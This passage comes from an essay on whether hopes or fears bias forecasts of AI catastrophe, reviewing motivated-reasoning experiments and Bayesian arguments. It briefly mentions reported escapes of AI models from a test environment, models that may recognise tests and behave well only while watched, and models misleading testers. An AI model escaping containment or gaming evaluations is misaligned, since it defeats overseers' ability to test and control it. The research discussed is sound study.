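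That "if" implies that a person with a mission would expect catastrophe to be likely unless people like her succeed, think alignment hard but solvable, and expect advanced AI within her working life. Her estimate of the risk without her side's efforts would be inflated, but her overall estimate might look moderate. People who think humanity is finished anyway have no such role. One of Valentine's readers suggested that believing the world is doomed appeals to them as a good excuse not to do the dishes. This is the only item on the critics' list that resembles wishful thinking in the strict sense, because the person gets something she wants from the bad outcome being certain.

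### Who would want to believe this?

People accused of these motives usually answer that they find the belief horrible. Bengio writes of the catastrophic possibilities that on some days he wishes he could "just brush them away". In the discussion under Valentine's essay, Kokotajlo said that it had been really nice, psychologically, to see his timelines lengthen after several years of shortening. Anyone who expects AI to kill her family has a very strong reason to look for a flaw in the argument, so if desire were biasing her estimate of the risk, the estimate should be low.

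Evidence that people came to their worry about AI reluctantly is a good answer to the claim that they want to be right. It doesn't answer the claim that vivid fear makes disaster seem likely, since fear can have that effect on people who hate the thought of disaster. Reluctance is also better evidence about how a belief began than about what sustains it ten years later, when the believer's colleagues, reputation and income may depend on it. Most of the evidence of reluctance comes from people's own accounts of how they changed their minds, which Kunda's work gives some reason to distrust.

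People accused of this bias can also reply that many of them were worried before they took up the work (a selection effect). Some worried people have a financial interest in the growth of AI companies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, among them co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment. A critic like Ng could reply that established companies gain from rules that hold back newcomers. That may explain why a co-founder with a large shareholding signed, but it is a strained explanation for a thousand staff, whose pay depends on their employers' growth. The letter does not show how likely any signatory thinks a catastrophe is.

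People can also act urgently without thinking a disaster is likely. Bengio recalls two physicists who disagreed in 1939 about how to treat the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi put it at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen and take every precaution. Someone who campaigns as Szilard did may agree with Fermi's 10%, so her desperation isn't proof that dread has raised her estimate. Bengio himself thinks certainty of doom is as unscientific as ridicule of it.

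### Where fear is not the explanation

Much of the case against high estimates has nothing to do with fear. Sempere's most persuasive complaint is that a small group of intelligent people has spent years building arguments for danger, while no comparable group has spent years building arguments against it, because people who find the idea silly tend to work on something else. Similarly, Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so a fair-minded visitor to a theological library may leave thinking that the defenders have the better arguments. This one-sided exposure is different from desirability bias and dread because it would mislead a calm reader in the same way, and removing a reader's fear of AI would not correct it.

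The same goes for some errors of reasoning. Sempere distrusts long chains of inference built on vague concepts such as "general intelligence". Katja Grace, who studies expert opinion on AI, guesses that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited, though she allows that this may be unfair. In her view, if there is some commercial pressure to build independent agents, for instance, they assume that such agents will arrive almost at once. That habit should shorten timelines and raise catastrophe estimates even in people who feel no dread about AI.

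Surveys can mix the two kinds of problem. In early 2024 Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, reported that half of 2,778 AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, said that many questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Some questions required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, complained that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruist organisations. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments, and that her colleagues'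 beliefs varied more than people assumed.

If the critics are right, someone else's worry, expressed in the wording of the questions, could have raised the answers of respondents who felt no dread themselves. The organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven answered. Dietterich read the questions and declined. If others who disliked the premise did the same, the sample would lean towards alarm even if every answer was honest. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't generally answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She guessed that junior people were more likely to reply, but it is unclear whether their estimates would be higher or lower than hers.

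## The view that AI disagreement can be explained without motives

In 2023, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the results of a forecasting tournament. The opening post, *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, reported that the median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3.9%. One reader was baffled by the gap and asked what might explain it. Someone replied that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the dangers.

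Another commenter objected that explaining views on AI risk by people's motives is "so easy to vary". The same explanation can be applied to the other camp, since AI developers gain profits and status when people think the risk is low. It can also be applied to nuclear war or climate change. A climate scientist's job depends on warming being serious, but that is not evidence for or against warming.

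The commenter accepted that motivated reasoning exists and may account for part of the gap, but wanted more evidence. An explanation based on incentives would have fitted any result. If the specialists had said 0.38% and the superforecasters 3.9%, a critic could have said that specialists protect the field that employs them, much as Russell explained the AI100 report.

Other readers suggested causes unrelated to motive. One contributor to *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* pointed out that 42% of the specialists had been to effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The same person suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The organisers had given participants a list of earlier estimates, mostly around 5%, and the superforecasters may have felt freer to depart from them. The wording of a question can also change answers greatly. Members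 of the public put the risk at 5% under one phrasing and 1 in 15 million under another, though their hopes were presumably the same in both cases.

### Forecasts that produce hopes

Suppose a pollster finds that people who want AI companies to move fast also give low catastrophe estimates. Wishful thinking would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary good sense. Take two people with identical values, who both think that a good outcome from advanced AI would be worth 1 unit and that a catastrophe would cost 20 (made-up figures). One puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%. To her, building advanced AI is worth

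0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.58

and she wants it built. The other puts the chance at 25%. To him it is worth

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 20 = −4.25

and he wants it stopped. Anyone with these values would switch sides at a risk of about 4.8%. The pollster sees a hopeful person with a low estimate and a fearful person with a high one, yet they want exactly the same things. Their estimates produced their attitudes to AI, and their attitudes had no effect on their estimates.

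People's answers to survey questions about whether they support AI or feel excited about it will correlate with their forecasts even if no one is biased, because their forecasts affect how they feel about AI. The wish that should matter most for a catastrophe estimate is for humanity to survive, and almost everyone has it. If two people both have this wish, its absence can't explain why they disagree about the risk. A critic who attributes their disagreement to motives has to point to something else that differs between them, such as a salary, a sick relative or the strength of their fear.

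Some people's feelings in this dispute do seem to have changed in response to their forecasts, as when Kokotajlo was relieved that his timelines had lengthened and Yudkowsky lost his early enthusiasm.

What people know can also shape both their hopes and their forecasts. A chemist who uses AI to screen drug molecules sees it succeed every week, while an auditor who tests models for deception sees it misbehave just as often. The chemist will probably like AI more and expect less harm from it, even if liking AI had no influence on forecasts. Matching the two on how many hours a week they read about AI would not remove the effect, for the reason Krizan and Windschitl gave about voters.

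Selection can create a gap between two groups' average estimates without anyone changing their mind. Imagine 1,000 computer scientists, half of whom put the risk at 20% and half at 1%, so that the average is 10.5%. Suppose one in ten of the worried half goes into AI safety, and one in a hundred of the others. The new field has 50 worried members and 5 unworried ones, so its average estimate is about 18%, while the average in the rest of the profession falls to about 10%. A journalist who compared the two groups would find a gap of about eight points and might attribute it to salaries.

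A commenter on the forum added that selection also affects the superforecasters. A good forecaster who came to think the risk was above 1% might already have left general forecasting for AI safety, so the remaining superforecasters would tend to be the unworried ones. Neither kind of selection explains how anyone first arrived at 20%, and dread could have contributed to that.

### Two readers of one reassuring report

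Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, and both read the same laboratory report that a new model passed its safety tests. They agree about what the report contains but disagree about how likely a laboratory would be to produce it. The first reader thinks the chance is 90% if alignment is easy and 10% if it is hard. The second puts the chances at 60% and 40%, because he suspects that a capable model might recognise a test and behave well during it, or that companies publish their best results.

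Bayes' rule says how far each should move. The new probability that alignment is hard is the share of all the ways of getting the report that run through "hard":

First reader: (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

Second reader: (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 40%

The two readers started with the same probability, read the same report and made no reasoning errors, yet one ended at 10% and the other at 40%. The second reader would need six reports like this one, each independent of the rest, to get below 10%.

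A third reader could move the other way. If she thinks a company facing a hard problem is more eager to reassure the public, she might say that such a report is 80% likely if alignment is hard and 50% likely if it is easy. The good news would then raise her probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 62%. This is correct on her assumptions, though to others it looks like stubborn dread.

Suppose that the first reader works for the laboratory. The ratio between her two figures, 0.9 to 0.1, multiplied her odds in favour of "easy" by 9, while the second reader's ratio was 1.5. The first reader may know the testing team, and someone with the same knowledge but no stake in the answer would also have said 9. Or such a person would have said 1.5, and her wish to work somewhere safe supplied the other factor of 6. She ends at 10% either way, since 1.5 × 6 is also 9.

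Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, writes the same point as an equation for anyone judging a claim:

log odds after the news = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × (motive)

The likelihood ratio is the 9 or the 1.5. The motive term measures how much more the person wants to believe the claim than to disbelieve it, and φ is her susceptibility to this motive, which is zero for a perfect Bayesian. An outsider who knows her prior and final beliefs can calculate the sum of the last two terms, but not the size of each.

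Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, studies how a wish to believe one thing distorts beliefs about other things connected with it. For instance, a wish to think well of a politician can affect a supporter's view of the newspapers that report on him. Similarly, an employee of an AI laboratory who wants to believe that alignment is going well could reason carefully about alignment itself, but her wish could lead her to think rather highly of her colleagues' tests, and she would feel that she was just following the evidence.

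Her starting estimate of 50% could also have come from a wish. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, consider this form of motivated reasoning nearly impossible to detect with any study design, because she would then respond to news exactly as an honest person with the same starting estimate would. They think it does less lasting harm than other forms, since people who start with different estimates converge as evidence accumulates. That is less reassuring for forecasts of extinction, because the most decisive evidence would come too late to help anyone converge.

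### The same trouble in climate research

Researchers faced this problem in politics well before the debate over p(doom). American Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to believe that human activity is a primary cause of climate change. A popular explanation is that people reject information that contradicts what they already believe. Druckman and McGrath (2019) reviewed the research in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* and concluded that it is equally consistent with people trying to be accurate but disagreeing about which evidence is credible.

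Randomised experiments can face the same difficulty. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two standard designs. In Outcome Switching, experimenters describe the same study to everyone but vary its conclusion, then ask how good the study was. In Party Cues, they vary who endorses the same information. Both designs require the random assignment to affect people's answers only through their political motive (the "excludability" assumption), but Tappin and colleagues argue that it often affects other things too.

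In an AI version of Outcome Switching, an experimenter would tell half of a group of worried researchers that a safety test cleared a model, tell the other half that the same test failed it, and ask everyone to rate the test. Lower ratings from those told that it cleared the model would look like bias, but could follow from their existing belief that such models are usually unsafe, since a test that clears an unsafe model is a poor test. Similarly, an adult whose bathroom scales show 30 kg will doubt the scales, whatever they would like to weigh. Party Cues has the same weakness, because people who trust a statement more when it comes from Anthropic than when it comes from Yudkowsky's institute may simply think that Anthropic's staff know more.

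The account without motives also has a weakness. If people may place any amount of trust in a source, then any two estimates, whether 2% and 25% or 10% and 40%, can both be rational given suitable levels of trust. "They trust different sources" can therefore be adjusted to fit a disagreement about as easily as "they want different things", and Druckman and McGrath claim only that the evidence is equally consistent with both. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test requires the experimenter to manipulate the desire itself. He argues that nobody had yet done so cleanly.

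### Assigning the wish by lot

The simplest such experiment on an AI question would use money, as in the example of the two companies competing for a contract. A psychologist asks a few hundred people how likely it is that METR's next published measurement will exceed a certain task length. Everyone reads the same summary of past results. A coin toss decides whether each participant will receive $100 if the measurement comes in above that length or $100 if it comes in below. The toss doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, reading or choice of career, so reverse causation, shared knowledge and selection can't explain any gap between the two groups' forecasts.

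Psychologists have run most experiments of this kind on games of chance. The AI version would share their main limitation, which is that $100 matters much less to people than a child's life or a decade's work. An experiment with stakes closer to a career might be possible. An AI safety fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose fellows by lottery, then ask winners and losers for their catastrophe estimates a year later. This would rule out selection effects, but the winners would also have spent the year hearing arguments that the losers had not, and those arguments might explain a gap between the two groups' estimates.

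Little and Nunnari separate such effects using the order in which people learn things. A Bayesian should reach the same belief from the same information, whatever order it came in. But someone who knows which side she is on before reading the information may interpret it differently from someone who finds out afterwards.

In their first study, the researchers showed 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans six real ballot propositions, each with supporters and opponents in both parties. They randomly chose which party's politicians appeared as supporters, and whether participants saw them before or after reading a reason for or against the measure. People found reasons more persuasive when the reasons matched their existing views, a result often mistaken for proof of bias. But learning the party's position first made no difference to their final views, so the researchers found no sign of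 motivated reading.

In the second study, the researchers left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. The difference was larger because they knew which side they would have to defend while they read.

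The experiment could be applied to AI almost unchanged. Participants would receive four findings about alignment, two encouraging and two discouraging, and write a short case that the problem is easy or that it is hard. Half would learn which side to argue before seeing the findings. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that activists and politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, because they spend their time arguing. If that is right, explanations without motives may account well for disagreement about AI among the public, but less well for disagreement among people who debate it for a living, on both sides.

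### Trust in a message that carries no information

Thaler's own test leaves people's wishes in place but removes any information a reasonable person could learn from. In June 2018 he recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 987 who passed his checks for attention and comprehension. One question gave the rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, as 54 per million, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave the median of their beliefs, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

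Each participant then saw a message that the answer was either higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, but Thaler did not tell them which. He asked them for the chance, in tenths, that the message came from True News, and a more accurate answer improved their odds of winning a $10 bonus.

Someone who thinks the true crime figure is equally likely to be higher or lower than her guess has no reason to find a message saying "higher" more credible than one saying "lower". Her guess already reflects everything she knows about crime and every source she trusts. A Bayesian would therefore rate both messages equally credible, as would someone who is merely slow to change her mind. If Republicans find "higher" more believable and Democrats find "lower" more believable, the remaining explanation is what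 they would like to be true.

On average, people rated a message that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was wider among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between those for the two kinds of political message. On the political questions, participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News, because the false messages pushed them further in the direction they were already wrong. Thaler replicated the findings a year later with a new sample and preregistered hypotheses.

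He also tested more mundane explanations. People may not understand medians, but the result held among those whose guess was exactly halfway between their own upper and lower bounds. They may have guessed carelessly at first and thought harder once they saw a message they liked, but they spent about as long on unwelcome messages as on welcome ones.

This is good evidence that motivated reasoning is real, and it gives some idea of its size. A welcome message gained nearly 4 points of credibility over a neutral one, which multiplies the odds by roughly 1.2. If the second reader of the laboratory report had a bias that big in favour of good news, his ratio would rise from 1.5 to 1.8, and he would finish at 36% instead of 40%. To reach the first reader's 10%, he would need ten or more such biased readings, all in the same direction. This evidence comes from politics, not AI, and small biases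 can add up over years of reading, but a single biased reading of this size explains very little of a 30-point gap.

For an AI version, the organisers would need questions with numerical answers that they know and the participants don't. They might ask in what percentage of trials a given model tried to mislead its testers, take each person's median estimate, and then tell them the answer is higher or lower. If laboratory staff put more trust in "lower" and safety campaigners in "higher", both would be reasoning from motives, and the experiment would measure the difference in trust in points. It could not show whether the campaigners' motive was fear, loyalty or pride. The organisers also could not ask about extinction this century, because nobody knows the answer.

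In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Thaler then used the design to test whether pleasant news is enough to cause the bias. Over 1,500 people answered questions about topics such as infant mortality and childhood leukaemia survival. They rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news (standard error 0.7), which is effectively no difference. In the same research, people rated news that favoured their party 5.3 points more likely to be true, and news that they had done better than expected on the questions 8.5 points more likely. Thaler concludes that feeling better about the world is not enough to distort people's reasoning, and that something like identity or self-image has to be involved.

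If this holds for AI, the general hope that it will cure diseases should bias forecasts less than an engineer's wish to think well of her own work. Bengio's allegation about the laboratories' leaders is closer to the engineer's case. However, the people who answered the leukaemia question did not know the children in it, so the result may not extend to someone whose own sister is ill.

### Watching the work, and asking "what if?"

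Another way to look for a motive is to record how people reach a conclusion. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tried this on four AI agents that write and run their own analyses. In one task, each agent received 20,000 synthetic medical records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The data were always the same, but Yang labelled the exposure as alcohol, "exposure X" or COVID-19 vaccination. The agents found harm most often under the alcohol label and least often under the vaccine label, which matched the beliefs Yang had measured beforehand.

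Yang points out that an agent's final answers can't show whether it combined a prior belief with the data, as Bayes' rule requires, or looked for an analysis that protected the belief. The logs of its work might show this. Some agents searched for longer or chose different statistical models when the label changed, which Yang treats as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. But he defines motivated reasoning as protecting a prior belief, and presumably none of the agents had anything to gain from alcohol being harmful. A psychologist who recorded what people forecasting AI outcomes look up might likewise find one of them reading every rebuttal of an alarming paper and none of a reassuring one. A prior belief could cause such lopsided research as easily as a wish could.

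In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) gave one group a fact that bore on a political belief and asked what they now believed. They gave another group the same fact as a hypothetical and asked what they would believe if it were true. According to Little and Nunnari, the real fact changed people's beliefs less than the hypothetical one did, particularly when the fact was unfavourable to their side. Lilley and Wheaton's explanation is that people have less reason to resist a hypothetical fact.

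This design suits catastrophe estimates because it doesn't require knowing the outcome. If independent testers found that a method of aligning models was reliable, researchers who are worried about AI and haven't yet heard the news could be split into two groups. One group would learn of the finding, and the other would only imagine it. If those imagining it say their estimate would drop from 20% to 10%, but those who learn of it drop only to 18%, the second group seems to be resisting good news. A bad finding would test engineers at AI labs in the same way.

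That result can also be explained without motives. People asked to imagine a finding have to take it as true, while people told of a real one may reasonably doubt it. To check this explanation, the experimenter would need to ask the second group how much they believed the testers, but their wishes could affect that answer too.

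## Does wanting an outcome make people expect it?

Since 1951, psychologists have randomly assigned people an outcome to want, mostly using packs of cards. The experimenter knows the true odds, and the prize gives participants a preference they didn't have before, although a card game is very different from the future of AI.

### The marked card

Krizan and Windschitl describe the first of these experiments, which the psychologist R. W. Marks ran with children. Marks laid out five pairs of card packs. Both packs in a pair held the same share of picture cards, and the share differed between pairs, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A child gained a point for drawing a picture card from the "winning" pack of a pair and lost a point for drawing one from the "losing" pack. Before each draw, Marks asked whether the child expected a picture card, and stressed that she wanted to know what the child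 really believed.

A child who relied only on the odds would give the same answer for both packs in a pair. When 10% of the cards in each pack were picture cards, almost half of the children expected a picture card from the winning pack, and none expected one from the losing pack.

Irwin played the same game with undergraduates in 1953 and got a much smaller effect. Across all the proportions, 61% expected the marked card when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points. This gives an odds ratio of 1.7 (61/39 divided by 48/52), where 1 would mean that the wish made no difference. The odds ratio for Marks's children was 15.9.

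Later research has confirmed that small children expect an outcome more when they want it, but not that they do this nine times as much as adults. Morgan (2025), in *Against The Odds*, tested four- and five-year-olds and adults with ten-card decks, and both groups predicted cards they wanted but were unlikely to get. Wente, Goddu and colleagues, in *Desires influence 4- to 6-year-old children's probabilistic judgments*, reported a similar influence among children in the United States and Peru.

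Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that the prize might change only what people say, because the game gives them no reason to keep their expectations apart from their wishes. Crandall and two colleagues then told participants that accuracy mattered, and the effect remained only in packs with equal numbers of marked and unmarked cards. In 1995, Budescu and Bruderman paid small sums for correct predictions and found the effect in uneven packs too, though it was weaker there. They also let some participants choose their own card while the experimenter chose for others, in case people felt they could influence the draw. Who chose the card made no difference in two of their three experiments.

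### Thirty studies

Krizan and Windschitl set out to combine all such experiments. They searched databases and asked two professional societies for unpublished work, but found only 30 studies, which surprised them given how many people take wishful thinking for granted. They sorted the studies by what people were forecasting and by whether people predicted an outcome or judged its likelihood. The table shows the pooled results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

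| Event | Form of forecast | Samples | People | Effect of wanting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Outcome prediction | 12 | 841 | odds ratio 2.26 (1.89 to 2.71) |
| Games of chance | Likelihood judgment | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| Contests and similar events | Likelihood judgment | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Contests and similar events | Outcome prediction | 0 | 0 | no studies |

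An odds ratio of 2.26 would mean, for example, that about 40% of people predict an outcome when they don't want it and 60% predict it when they do. That is a big change for a prize of a few cents or points.

The other measure, g, is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If that spread is 15 percentage points, for example, a g of 0.20 means the wish moved the average by 3 points, and a g of 0.01 means it moved the average by 0.15 points.

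These averages are less reliable than they look, because there are few studies and because of how Krizan and Windschitl pooled them. They used a fixed-effect method, which assumes that every study measures the same true effect and gives larger studies more weight. That assumption suits the card predictions, whose results differ no more than chance would produce, but not the contests, whose five results range from −0.21 to 1.30, far too widely for chance. The interval of 0.08 to 0.31 for the contests is therefore too narrow. An unweighted average of the five would be 0.52. On the other hand, Krizan and Windschitl had to leave out two experiments on such events that found no effect, because the original article didn't report enough figures.

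The results behind the zero average for likelihood judgments in games of chance also varied. In half of them, people gave lower probabilities to the outcomes they wanted. Biner and colleagues found the opposite when they offered people a hamburger for picking the winning card out of ten. Those the researchers had made hungry were more confident of winning.

Paying for accuracy made little difference to the card predictions. The odds ratio was 2.09 in studies with an accuracy incentive and 2.31 in those without, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only five samples, with 192 people in total, had the incentive, and Krizan and Windschitl warn against concluding that it has no effect. Incentives may matter more for probability estimates. Pruitt and Hoge had people judge the chance that a light would flash. Wanting the flash raised the estimates of people not paid for accuracy (g = 0.55).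 The effect was smaller and not statistically significant among those paid for accuracy (g = 0.35).

Bets are hard to interpret as evidence of what people expect. In a 1966 experiment, 62% of participants bet more on cards they wanted than on cards they didn't, and 22.5% did the reverse. The majority may have overestimated their chances of getting the cards they wanted, or they may just have disliked betting against themselves, since someone who bets on a card that will cost her money can win the bet only if she also loses money on the card.

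### Failing to find it

Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1993) looked for wishful thinking in probability estimates and mostly didn't find it. In four experiments, reported in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, they showed people a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing one colour at random. People who would gain if that colour was drawn gave no higher probabilities than people who would lose.

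They then tested events without known odds. Participants read short stories about two rivals, such as firms competing for a contract, and judged each one's chances of winning. Asking participants to imagine owning shares in one firm, which had no bearing on the contest, did not make them think it more likely to win. Promising them a real prize if one side won did make them think that side slightly more likely to win (g = 0.15).

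In Bar-Hillel and Budescu's last experiment, participants estimated the probability that the Dow Jones index would move by 20 points or more within a week. Some would get a ticket for a $75 lottery if it did, and others if it didn't. The two groups' estimates did not differ. But the most accurate participant would also get $20, and participants' comments suggested that this might have kept their wishes from affecting their estimates.

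Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup Results*, promised people money if a randomly chosen team won its next World Cup soccer match. These people rated the team's chances higher than did people whose money depended on its opponent. The researchers then repeated the study without money, telling participants only that one team was "of special interest", and found the same gap. Attention alone could therefore explain the first result, since people who have a reason to think about a team may think mostly of the ways it could win.

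In any experiment that gives people a stake, including the AI experiment with the coin toss, a higher estimate might come from thinking about the outcome rather than wanting it. A participant who would win $100 if METR's next measurement exceeded some length will think about it exceeding that length. Adding a group that is told about the outcome but has no money at stake would separate the two effects.

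Other contests gave clearer results. Price divided people into two arbitrary teams for a darts match, and each side rated its own players' chances 3 to 10 points higher than the other side did. William Klein promised participants $15 if one of two competitors won a dot-counting game. The promise raised their estimates of that competitor's chances only if they had first seen that competitor win a round. Krizan and Windschitl paired people with a teammate for a trivia contest and paid them more if the teammate won. Participants were too optimistic about their teammate in easy categories such as fast food and too pessimistic in hard ones such as baroque music, but overall they showed no bias towards their own side.

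### Guessing in your own favour

To explain why a prize would change a yes-or-no prediction but not a probability estimate, *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) proposes that people usually read the evidence fairly, and that their wishes matter when the answer feels like a guess. Someone predicting whether a card drawn from five marked and five unmarked ones will be marked has to guess, so she gives the answer she would like. Even if only four of the ten are marked, she can predict a marked card without contradicting herself, because one will come up 40% of the time. If she is asked for the probability instead, the answer is 40% whatever she hopes. The paper calls this the biased-guessing account.

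Researchers had to rule out three rival explanations for why people predict the outcomes they want. In the old experiments, the person asking the question knew which card the participant wanted and could have given it away by tone of voice. Wanting an outcome might also distort how people see the evidence, so that four cards in ten look like a lot. Or people might see the evidence accurately but need less of it before predicting an outcome they want.

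To rule out the influence of tone of voice, the researchers had a computer tell each of 15 students privately what a card was worth. Each student saw 30 decks of ten cards, with three to seven marked cards in each deck. Drawing a marked card would win the student a dollar, lose a dollar or do nothing, and every correct prediction earned 25 cents. Students predicted a marked card 69% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50% when it would do nothing and 38% when it would lose them a dollar. The effect was largest when five of the ten cards were marked.

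People in this game expected the bad card less often than a neutral one (38% compared with 50%), which is consistent with wishful thinking. A severity effect would have made them expect it more often, so the result is some evidence against the argument that dread inflates estimates of AI danger. However, they stood to lose only a dollar, which is not much to dread.

Testing the other explanations required a different kind of question. In the second experiment, 39 students answered trivia questions such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. They might receive a dollar if the whale was louder, whichever animal they named, plus 25 cents for a correct answer. People have only vague ideas about whales, which leaves room for wishes to distort how they read the evidence. If wishes did this, or made people accept an answer on less evidence, the effect should have been at least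 as large as with cards. But students chose an answer 58% of the time when they wanted it to be true and 52% when they didn't, a difference that could be chance. The gap was 26 points among the 15 students who played the card game in the same experiment.

The researchers then wrote questions that students could only guess at, such as whether Paris got its police force in 1667 or 1676. On these questions, the effect of wanting an answer returned. Thirty students chose an answer 48% of the time when they wanted it to be true and 31% when they didn't. When the researchers later asked for probabilities, the students mostly said 50%, and their wishes had no detectable effect on the numbers. I put less weight on this experiment than on the others because the difference in results between these questions and the ordinary ones was not statistically significant.

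A fourth experiment compared two ways of answering in the card game. Half of the 46 students pressed one of two buttons, and half moved a marker along a line from "definitely" one card to "definitely" the other. Students using the buttons chose the marked card 72% of the time when they wanted it and 38% when they didn't. The marker's average position on the line was 52.8% when students wanted the card and 47.8% when they didn't. A 5-point gap like this would turn up about one time in twelve if wishes had no effect.

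In the last experiment, 44 students gave two answers for each deck on a sliding scale, one for their "statistical assessment" and one for their "hunch or intuition". Hoping for a card had no effect on the assessments but raised the hunches. This shows that a continuous scale, such as a percentage scale, does not protect people from wishful thinking when they are invited to guess.

### Toy cars and robots

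One row of the 2007 table was empty because nobody had yet tested yes-or-no predictions about events that were neither pure luck nor trivia. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues (2022) tested such predictions with toy car races in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They assigned 53 students to a blue team or a yellow team and promised a snack if the team won enough races. Before each race, the student picked up and examined the two cars, then predicted a winner. Some pairs looked evenly matched, while in others one car was plainly better.

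When the cars were evenly matched, 75% of the yellow team's predictions were for the yellow car, compared with 43% of the blue team's. When blue looked faster, hardly anyone picked yellow, and the teams differed by 8 percentage points. When yellow looked faster, the difference was under 3 points and could have been due to chance. So the students' wishes mattered most in near-ties, as the biased-guessing account implies.

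But the account also implies that luck should make wishful predictions easier, because a chance event can go either way. The researchers ran half of the races on smooth tracks and half on a board full of bumps and posts, where the slower car sometimes won. Students noticed the difference, but their bias was about the same on both. Adding more obstacles in a later study of 72 students didn't change this. In a study of 128, the researchers hung a sign over the track that read either "Opportunity Parkway" or "Hazard Parkway", and that made no difference either.

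The experimenters who ran the car races knew which team each student was on, a weakness the 2010 studies had taken care to avoid. The researchers' second design also avoids it, because its 256 participants took part online. Each participant wanted one of two robots to win. The robots held up grids of 400 coloured squares for four seconds, and the robot with more squares of a given colour won. When the computer counted all the squares, so that luck played no part, a robot's supporters still picked it about 13 percentage points more often than the other robot's supporters did. When the computer counted only one randomly chosen section of each grid, the gap was about 20 points.

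The researchers pooled all the studies in both designs and estimated the bias at d = 1.11, on the same scale as g, where a value above 0.8 usually counts as large. Each person's score was an average over many trials, which reduces noise and makes the effect look bigger than it would in a single prediction. Still, people leaned towards the side they wanted when predicting real contests on evidence they could examine, so hopes can influence predictions about more than cards and unanswerable trivia.

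### "Who will win?" and "Who is likelier to win?"

Unlike a percentage, a yes-or-no prediction has only two possible answers and states what will happen rather than how likely it is. Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023), in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, separated these two differences. They showed 269 students six minutes of a women's college basketball game and promised each student a candy bar if a randomly assigned team won. They stopped the film with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball and was one point behind.

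Half of the students said which team would win, and the other half said which team was more likely to win. The two questions are logically equivalent, and both groups had the same two options. In the first group, 75% picked their own team. In the second, 49% did, so their hopes had no visible effect. In a separate survey, people thought a coworker who asked "which team will win?" was more interested in their hunch than one who asked which team was more likely to win.

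Another experiment repeated this with an obstacle race in which one runner, Hobie, stayed slightly ahead of another, Cody. This time, each of the 314 students had a reason to hope for one of them, because they would rate funny animal pictures if their runner won and write about a painful loss if he didn't. Again, more people favoured their own runner when asked who would win (82%) than when asked who was more likely to win (68%) or when using a six-point scale (65%). The form of the question affected only the answers of Cody's supporters, 82% of whom said he would win but only 44% of whom said he was more likely to.

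That 44% is still too high, since Cody was behind throughout. Only 15% of Hobie's supporters, who had seen the same pictures, thought Cody more likely to win, a difference of 29 points. Answers to a later question that asked for percentages also favoured people's own runners. Park and colleagues suggest one possible reason the race differed from the basketball game. Students knew before watching the race that they would have to make a forecast, which may have led them to interpret what they saw in their runner's favour from the start.

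Professionals' yes-or-no predictions can also conflict with their probability estimates. Park and colleagues describe a 2020 study of petroleum experts, many of whom predicted that a well would find oil while putting the chance below 30%. The study did not randomly assign which outcome the experts hoped for, so wishful thinking is only one possible explanation. Whatever the reason, an expert who answers yes to "will it work?" may not think the probability is above one half.

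### Whether people read the evidence fairly

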